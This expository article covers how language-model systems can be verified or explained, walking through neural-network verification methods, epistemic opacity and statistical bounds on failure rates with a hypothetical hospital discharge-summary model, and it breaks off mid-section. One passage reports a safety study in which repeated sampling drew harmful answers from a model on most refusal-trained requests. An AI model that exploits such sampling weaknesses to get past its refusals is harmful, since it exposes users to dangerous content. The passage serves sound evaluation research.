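# Whether systems built on large language models can be verified or explained, and how their hidden defects pass to adapted models

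## What does it mean to verify or explain a system built on a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Chat assistants and coding tools are built on such models, usually with a good deal of other software around them, such as standing instructions, filters, databases and links to other programs. The model and everything around it make up an LLM-based system. To verify such a system is to show that it does what it should, and to explain it is to say why it did what it did. Both words cover several different tasks, and a result about one can easily be mistaken for a result about another.

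### How a model produces an answer

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model, and every token has a number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how a chat program handles a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The program places the question after a system prompt, a standing instruction the user does not see, and splits the combined text into tokens. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes these lists through the layers of a neural network.

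The network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the network calculates from the weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. Most current models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to mix information from other tokens into each token's list of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets a model connect "it" with "class". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

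A forward pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores to probabilities with an operation called softmax, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so the probability of "all" rises to .59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to .95 at 0.1.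 If the software always takes the most probable token, the same text put through the same model gives the same answer.

The model itself is therefore a fixed mathematical function from texts to probabilities, while an answer usually comes from a long series of random draws. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the same example, "all" has a probability of .44 and "the" has a probability of .77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34. Over several hundred tokens, the probability of any exact wording becomes tiny. A useful requirement on answers must describe a whole class of acceptable wordings, which is much harder to write down than one correct output. The basic training methods favour predictable and coherent text, so they do not identify that class either, and Jurafsky and Martin point out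 that nothing in these methods enforces truth.

### From a foundation model to an adapted one

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over enormous quantities of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each prediction. Developers then usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of answers ranked by people or another model, and on problems whose answers a program can check. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that serves as the starting point for many others. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Adaptation is anything someone does to fit such a model to a task.

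A hypothetical hospital wants software that summarises a patient's notes when the patient is discharged. A discharge summary records the stay, including test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, clinicians now compile it by hand from records that are about 80% free text. The hospital downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published the weights. It can run and alter the model on its own machines, but it had no part in the original training and has never seen the training data.

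It could fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on its own past notes and summaries. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheaper method. It freezes each original table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the hospital trains only 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in *W*. *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method could cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in experiments that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the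 added tables could hold. The maker's *W* remains in the sum unchanged, whatever the hospital adds to it.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The hospital puts instructions, perhaps with a worked example, before each patient's notes, which change only the model's activations. In distillation, the hospital would train a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of the first, and the two models need not share any weights.

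Published studies describe systems much like the invented hospital's. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on more than 40,000 patient records so that it can write discharge summaries. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares open models fine-tuned for the same task with a variant of LoRA to proprietary models, such as GPT-4, that were given prompts, some with one worked example.

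### Proof and testing

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. The hospital might specify that every drug in the summary must also appear in the notes. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification on every input the specification covers. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for substantial software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results. This requires an oracle, a fixed procedure that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable.

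Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input, because it reasons about the structure of the computation. One of the tokens in the *Origin of Species* example is number 104,807, so that vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries, and there are more than 10 to the power of 500 possible inputs just 100 tokens long. Most of these are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are far too many to test. However, a proof establishes only what the specification states. The hospital's rule about drugs does not mention doses, so a system that provably obeys it could still print the right drug at ten times the right dose. Checking whether a specification captures what the ward needs is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

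Verification methods differ in which mistakes they can make. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can certify every true one. Suppose a program computes *x* − *x* for some *x* between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges treats the two *x*'s as unrelated and concludes that the result lies between −1 and 1. That conclusion is true, so the method remains sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot certify the equally true claim that the result is below 0.5. When a sound but incomplete method fails to certify a system, the system may therefore still be correct. In testing, by contrast, one genuine failure refutes the claim that a system always meets its specification, but a thousand passes do not rule out a failure on the next input.

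### What "verify" can refer to

Someone who tells the hospital that its system "is verified" might be talking about any of four objects.

The narrowest thing one can verify or explain is the function that the model's weights define. One could prove, for example, that the score for one token stays above the score for another as long as certain activations stay within a given range. Such a theorem is only about numbers, not about the things the text describes, such as patients or drugs.

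A claim about the model's behaviour over a set of inputs comes closer to what the hospital cares about. For example, the claim could be that for every note that records a penicillin allergy, the summary mentions the allergy, or does so with a probability of at least 99.9%. Stating this exactly requires defining the set of notes, deciding what counts as a mention, and accounting for the random draws.

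The software around the model is ordinary code, which proof methods have a record of verifying successfully. This code can enforce rules such as not sending a summary to the family doctor until a hospital doctor has signed it. The same holds for agents, which are language models that can call other programs. As Jurafsky and Martin describe them, the model only generates tokens, some of which name an action such as a database search. A program outside the model must carry out the action, and a programmer can write that program to block it.

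The last object is a single output. A person or a program can check that every drug in this summary matches the notes, but they learn nothing about later summaries. That is enough for many purposes, depending on what the check examines. Some training methods reward "verifiable" properties of a response, such as its length, its format or the presence of a keyword. Jurafsky and Martin note that these checks do not test whether the response is correct, so a summary that names the wrong kidney could pass all of them.

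A result about one of these objects seldom applies to the others. For example, proving that the hospital never sends an unsigned summary does not improve the text the doctor signs. The hospital could also check every summary it sends without proving anything about the model.

### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a summary leaves out a blood thinner that the patient was taking, and the doctor asks why. One kind of answer describes the mechanism. In a neural network, this means finding what Millière and Buckner call a circuit, the part of the network that causes the behaviour, and working out what it computes. They point out that researchers may be able to read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased information about singular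 and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Tools for this work cover only part of what a large model computes.

Another kind of explanation identifies the inputs that affected the output. The hospital's engineers could delete one paragraph of the notes, run the model again with random sampling turned off, and see whether the blood thinner reappears in the output. If it does, the omission depended on that paragraph, though the test doesn't show how.

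The doctor probably wants a different kind of explanation, a reason she can use, such as "the notes record that the drug was stopped on day three." She can check that against the chart and correct it if it is wrong. A language model will produce such a sentence on request, but it does so by sampling tokens, just as it produced the summary, and the sentence may have no connection with what caused the omission. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such fluent explanations reflect anything like comprehension. The sentence can still be useful to the doctor, because the chart shows whether the drug was stopped regardless of what happened inside the network, but engineers can't tell from it alone what to repair.

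### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers had a name for part of this difficulty, epistemic opacity, before language models existed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge, such as the steps that justify a result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

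Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the idea of opacity, defining it as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for the person who must decide. In the ward example, a research team might take a month to trace one omission, but the doctor has perhaps ten minutes before the patient leaves. The same computation could therefore become transparent to the team and stay opaque to her.

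In the discussion under Schliesser's essay, Kenny Easwaran suggested that much of this is the same in character as relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, objected that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but no auditor can do this for a language model. The objection has force, but it conflates recording what a system did with understanding why. Schliesser likewise complains that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. But a hospital that holds the model's weights could in principle store the input and every random draw, repeat the run, and record each activation. It would then have a complete record of the computation, but could only partly explain what the numbers mean.

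Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep neural networks. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), his view is that nobody can tell how such a network represents the thing it is about. It is disputed whether opacity comes from the observer or the network. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits. If so, giving doctors more training or time would not remove it. Claus Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, so a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more useful for the hospital because it allows a tool to reduce opacity without eliminating it.

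### Known and unknown failure modes

Two well-known failure modes in discharge documents are omission and hallucination, which *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines for discharge instructions. Omission means leaving out important clinical information that is in the reference text and needed for safe care. Hallucination means adding clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. People can look for these failures once they have names for them. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which of each pair a physician had written. The generated summaries scored lower on completeness and about the same on correctness, and the reviewers rejected nine of them (3.1%).

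An unknown failure mode is one that nobody has yet identified, so no one has written a test for it. An undetected error can still belong to a known mode, as when a tired reader fails to notice that a summary omits an allergy. As an example of an unknown mode, the invented hospital's model might describe injuries in milder words whenever the notes mention a complaint against the staff. Its summaries could still get every drug right and include every required item. A reviewer who reads one summary at a time, using a form that covers completeness and correctness, would be unlikely to see the pattern, and the pattern would violate none of the hospital's specifications.

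A proof can also miss unforeseen failures, because people write its specification about what they have thought of. But proving that a program obeys a broad prohibition can rule out failures that the prohibition's author never imagined. If the hospital proves that the summarising program cannot open a network connection, it has ruled out every leak by that route. No such rule can exclude the milder wording, because that defect lies in the meaning of the text. If the pattern was already in the weights that the hospital downloaded, the maker's tests had missed it too.

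## What can be proved about a model's internal computation?

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate what a forward pass does with one input. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove something about a whole set of inputs, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given photograph. They have good methods for networks much smaller and simpler than a language model. These methods are considerably weaker on networks that use attention, and most of what they can prove has little to do with what a hospital would want to know about its discharge summaries.

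### Bounding the worst case

A verification problem consists of a network with fixed weights, a set of allowed inputs and a requirement on the output. For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the correct class scores higher than every other class. The margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score, so the requirement holds if the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is positive. Finding the smallest margin exactly often takes too much computation, so most tools calculate a lower bound on it instead. If the lower bound is positive, the requirement is proved.

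Neural networks alternate between layers that multiply and add, which are easy to analyse, and nonlinear functions, which are not. The nonlinear function that verification researchers have studied most is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Here is a network small enough to verify by hand, with one input *x* between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

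Below 0, both terms are 0. From 0 to 0.5, the output equals *x*. Above 0.5, both terms grow at the same rate, so the output stays at 0.5, its true maximum.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, calculates a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. In this network the first ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the second gives something between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible difference is 1 − 0, so the method gives an upper bound of 1 for *y*. This bound is correct but twice the real maximum, because the first ReLU reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, where the second gives 0.5 rather than 0. As in the earlier example of *x* − *x*, the method does not account for both terms depending on the same *x*.

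Linear relaxation preserves part of that dependence. The verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line a(x − 0.5), for any slope *a* from 0 to 1. It follows that

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5)

Both lines are now in one formula, so the *x* terms can cancel. With *a* = 0.5 they cancel completely, and the bound is 0.75 for every *x*. With *a* = 0 the bound is 1, no better than before. The CROWN family of verifiers applies this idea to whole networks. A later member, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

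Branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0 and *y* cannot exceed 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals *x*, and a slope of 1 for the second gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The larger of the two bounds, 0.5, is the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors.

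Now suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. This is true, but intervals give an upper bound of 1 and the linear relaxation gives 0.75, so only branch-and-bound can certify it. All three methods are sound, but a looser one certifies fewer true requirements because more fall in the gap between the real extreme and the calculated bound. The gap tends to widen with depth, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, though it adds that they work well in practice.

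*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests a small recurrent language model, which reads text one character at a time and carries a running state forward. The experiment measured how large a change to the input could be while a verifier could still prove that a prediction stayed the same. On six samples, the interval method could not certify any change at distances of 128 steps or more. A tighter method, which uses shapes called zonotopes to track quantities with a common source, still certified changes of 0.042 to 0.115 at a distance of 1,024, but took 135 seconds rather than 3. In a first run, an automated search for harmful changes found none at distances of 8 or more, even among changes as large as 10. The search could have missed some, but the network may be about a hundred times more robust than the zonotope method proved.

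### Why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete

Branch-and-bound eventually gives an exact answer for a ReLU network, because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, and the network is linear once these states are fixed. However, a network with 300 undecided ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of states. Good bounds can let a verifier discard most of them, but this is not guaranteed.

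In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a forbidden output is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if one can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. An algorithm that solved the network problem quickly for every ReLU network would therefore also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

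The logic puzzle 3-SAT can be translated into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Values such as 0.5 have no meaning in the puzzle, but requiring the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 excludes them, because it is 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. Input values that make all these expressions 0 exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such values exist could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

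This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their Reluplex program on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Four programs also solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. By contrast, the corresponding question is undecidable for some idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

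Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classified 83.5% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of the images when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%.

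### Why attention is hard

A ReLU takes one number and returns one number, so a verifier can enclose it between two lines. Attention is harder to enclose because the verifier has to combine several uncertain quantities at each step. The network first calculates a score for each token by multiplying two lists of activations, both of which depend on the input. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so a change in any score alters every weight. The network then multiplies these weights by further activations, called values, and adds the results.

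Suppose three tokens have fixed values of 0, 1 and 2, and the verifier is given only that each score is between 0 and 1. The output is the softmax-weighted average of the values, and it must never fall below 0.6.

One approach is to bound each weight separately. A weight is smallest when its own score is 0 and the other two are 1, which gives 1/(1 + 2e), or about 0.155. Using this minimum for the second and third tokens gives

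1 × 0.155 + 2 × 0.155 = 0.466

This bound is too low to prove the requirement, and no set of scores can produce it as an output, because the second weight reaches its minimum only if the third score is 1, while the third weight does so only if that score is 0. Adding the condition that the weights sum to 1 raises the bound to 0.579, which is still too low.

The exact minimum occurs when the first score is 1 and the others are 0. The output is then (0 × e + 1 + 2)/(e + 2), or about 0.636, so the exact calculation proves that the requirement holds.

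Trial and error can find this minimum for three tokens, but a long text needs a general method. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) provide one in *Vertex-Softmax*. If all the scores but one stay fixed, the average moves in only one direction as the remaining score increases, so it is lowest at one end of that score's range. Applying this to every score leaves 2 to the power of *K* combinations for *K* tokens, which is still too many. They also prove that the minimum can always be reached by giving the tokens with the lowest values, up to some cutoff, their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. This leaves only *K* + 1 combinations. In the example, these give averages of 1, 0.636, 0.733 and 1, so the minimum is 0.636. For 128 tokens, there are 129 combinations to compare instead of about 3 × 10 to the power of 38.

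Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can find a better bound from the same information, which consists of fixed values and a separate range for each score. But all the scores come from the same input, so the worst combination within their ranges may be one that no real input produces. In a real network the values vary too, and the verifier has to replace them with bounds, so the proof for the whole network remains approximate even though the method solves one step of attention exactly.

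### From toy transformers to deployed models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small classifiers that tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Each image consisted of 16 patches, which served as tokens. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard CROWN verifier certified 20.3% of the images that the classifiers got right. With the exact softmax step, the figure rose to 77.8%. When pixels could change by up to 0.05, it rose from 0.2% to 26.0%. Both methods did much worse on classifiers for all ten digits. With changes of up to 0.02, the standard verifier certified 3.3% of images, and the exact softmax step raised this to 12.9%.

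The gains were also smaller when the attention layer was followed by further nonlinear layers, as it is in a real transformer. For a classifier of clothing pictures that was right about 71% of the time, the share of all test images certified against changes of up to 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. In a similar test on digits, the combined verifier took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. The exact softmax calculation took about 0.02% of the combined verifier's time, and nearly all the rest was spent calculating the input ranges it needs.

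In a separate experiment, they generated artificial rows of attention scores of different lengths. With four tokens, their method certified 18.0% of cases and an earlier softmax bound certified 12.8%. With 16 tokens the figures were 0.7% and 0%, and with 32 or more neither method certified any. Many of the uncertified requirements may have been true, since with 32 tokens the strongest attacks still left the margin slightly positive on average. Length is not the only factor, since a two-digit classifier with 49 tokens reached 92.5% certification at a change of 0.03. The artificial rows still suggest that an exact softmax step will not by itself make verification work on long inputs, such as a patient's notes, which can easily run to thousands of tokens.

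The annual competition shows more broadly what the best tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four of the sets.

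| Network | Weights | What may vary | Result for α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 measurements | Settled all 186 problems |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | Settled all 1,080 problems |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel value to all 150,528 | Proved all 18 problems |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 colour values, by 1/255 each | Proved 123 of 200 problems |

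The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but it contains no attention. The proposers of the transformer problems had even simplified the networks to make verification possible, using only two or three layers and replacing the usual normalisation step, which rescales the activations, with one that is easier to analyse. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs caution because the proposers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty program that certified everything would have received the same score. They acknowledge that this set may not expose unsound tools. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

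The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which researchers have fine-tuned to write discharge summaries, is about 100,000 times larger than these transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a more realistic language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its method tries to certify that the most probable next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. It estimates how far the true computation can depart from a linear approximation and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a change of 0.002, but some certificates in the tests were false. A factor of 2 left no false certificates among 450 tested combinations, but lowered the share of cases certified to 40%. These certificates are not proofs, because the safety factor rests on test results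 and a certificate could still be false on a new input.

A method that has been proved correct can still fail when implemented, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results, and because verifiers contain bugs like other software. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

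### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

Another strategy is to convert the transformer into something easier to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted automata. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads each token, and each move has a number attached. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the numbers along each possible path through the states and adds the results. If the weights represent probabilities, the automaton describes how likely each text is. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for checking properties of automata and for deciding whether two automata are equivalent.

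The conversion starts by rewriting attention as a calculation that reads the tokens one at a time, updating a running total of the softmax weights and a running average of the values. The formula that Agarwal and colleagues print divides by the total weight once too often, but leaving out the last division corrects it. A more serious limitation is that the query token, which is the last one in the text, must be specified before the calculation begins. The calculation therefore reproduces attention at one position and does not by itself yield a single recurrent network that handles every text.

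The next step uses only the function's outputs, so it does not depend on that equivalence. Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the function's output for that beginning and ending joined. If many rows are combinations of a few others, a small automaton can reproduce the table, and it needs as many states as the table has independent rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds the automaton or, if the table is too complicated, an approximation with fewer states.

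The conversion loses information in two ways. The table has to stop at some maximum length, so the automaton carries no guarantee for longer texts. Keeping fewer states than the table requires adds an error even for the shorter ones. Agarwal and colleagues bound the total error by

ε + γ + 2δ

Here ε is the recurrent network's error in describing the original distribution, γ is the error from the approximation on short texts, and δ bounds the probability of longer texts. A safety proof about the automaton applies to the model only up to the total error. If the automaton provably never recommends a certain fatal dose and the total error is 0.01, the model could still recommend that dose in up to 1% of its answers. The transformer analysed also has just one attention layer, while deployed models have dozens, along with components that the definition leaves out.

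The table would be too large for the method to be used directly on a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10 billion two-token texts, so a table with beginnings and endings of up to two tokens would have about 10²⁰ cells. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they describe the table's exponential growth as a basic obstacle. They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

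### Do these proofs cover what users need?

Most of the proofs described so far establish robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the output. This makes some sense for an image classifier, because a slightly altered photograph still shows the same object. Text has no equally natural notion of a small change. A verifier can vary the numbers in a token's embedding continuously, but a user can only replace one token with another. The region around an embedding may contain no other token, and then the proof covers only the original text. Phrases with few tokens in common, such as "allergic to penicillin" and "came out in hives after amoxicillin", could also require the same warning in a discharge summary.

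The sentence classifiers in the competition come from an attempt to deal with this problem. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed them, generated variations of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turned each variation into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the results and asked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere inside it. The best verifiers found that it did in 418 cases and did not in 662. These results don't translate directly into facts about sentences, because a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier and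 takes the larger model's numbers as given.

Robustness is different from correctness. If a model omits a patient's allergy, a robustness certificate may prove only that the model will still omit it when the notes change slightly. Verification has been more useful for systems that advise aircraft, because their inputs are physical measurements and engineers can use those measurements to specify when a particular turn would be dangerous. The hospital has no comparable measurements for specifying its rule about allergies.

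A certificate like those for GPT-2 covers the most probable token after one forward pass, but generating a summary takes hundreds of passes. When the software draws tokens at random, a dangerous token can also become more likely without changing which token is most probable. A guarantee about the summary would have to bound the probabilities of whole answers.

A proof of this kind also applies only to the exact weights that the verifier analysed. If the maker of a foundation model proved something about it, the hospital would have to verify the model again after fine-tuning, even with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds an update to them. Some tools, including Vanderbilt University's NNV, can bound the effect of limited changes to the weights, but the user has to specify how large those changes may be.

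Small verified networks may still be useful alongside a large model. Casadio and colleagues suggest using them as filters that check inputs before they reach the large model. If the hospital could describe the inputs to be blocked, it could then have a proof about the filter, but the model that writes the summaries would remain unverified.

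## Can the probability of a bad answer be bounded?

The proofs so far cover single forward passes, but the hospital needs a bound on the probability that a whole answer is unacceptable. A tester can estimate such a bound by sampling many answers and counting the failures. Someone with the weights can also read the probabilities from the model and add them up. Both methods work on real language models, but what they guarantee is narrower than the word "guarantee" suggests.

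### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose the hospital runs one patient's notes through its model 10,000 times. The oracle is a program that looks for the patient's penicillin allergy in each summary, and it accepts all 10,000. The true failure probability *p* may still be above zero. It is unlikely to be as high as 0.001, because a model with that failure rate would produce 10,000 clean summaries in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

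(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

At this failure rate, a service that gave a million answers a day would produce 300 unacceptable ones. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need to check about three million answers and find none unacceptable.

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If *x* of *n* answers fail, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

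Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed from k = 0 to k = x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The left side is the probability of *x* failures or fewer, and α is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 in the example. A matching equation for *x* failures or more gives a lower bound. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues use both bounds and split α between them, which raises the upper bound in the example to 0.00037. They point out that the lower bound stays at zero until the tester sees a failure, which may take a huge number of samples.

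The 95% means that if many testers repeated the experiment, at most 5% would get an upper bound below the true value. This holds only if the answers are independent, the model and its settings stay the same, and the tester fixes the number of answers in advance. Trying several candidate prompts on the same data also weakens the result, because one of them may do well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted risk of error, α, by the number of candidates. If the hospital tried 20 versions of its instructions and kept the best, it would use an α of 0.0025, and the bound for a clean run would double to 0.0006.

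The hospital also can't use 10,000 summaries of one patient's notes to bound the failure rate for the next patient. It could instead draw 10,000 patients at random and generate one summary for each. The same formula would then bound the average failure rate for similar patients, although the rate could be much higher in a small group of them.

Many safety tests draw only one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the most probable token was always chosen. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

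Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such small probabilities that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, and draw answers from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and give harmless answers a weight of zero. The average weight estimates the original failure probability. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate. If the altered model seldom produces some harmful answer that the original does produce, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

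In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate to a larger set of prompts by fitting a curve to the ten highest probabilities. With 900 test prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve and on the later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts.

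### Adding up the probabilities of answers

A model assigns every answer an exact probability, which sampling does not use. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) uses these probabilities to calculate bounds that need no confidence level. Its program, also called BEAVER, arranges the possible answers to one prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

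The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier. Some are complete answers that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is the total probability of the accepted answers. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. Both bounds hold at every step, because the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1.

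BEAVER always picks the most probable unresolved item. If the item is a complete answer, the oracle labels it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs one forward pass and replaces the item with all its possible continuations.

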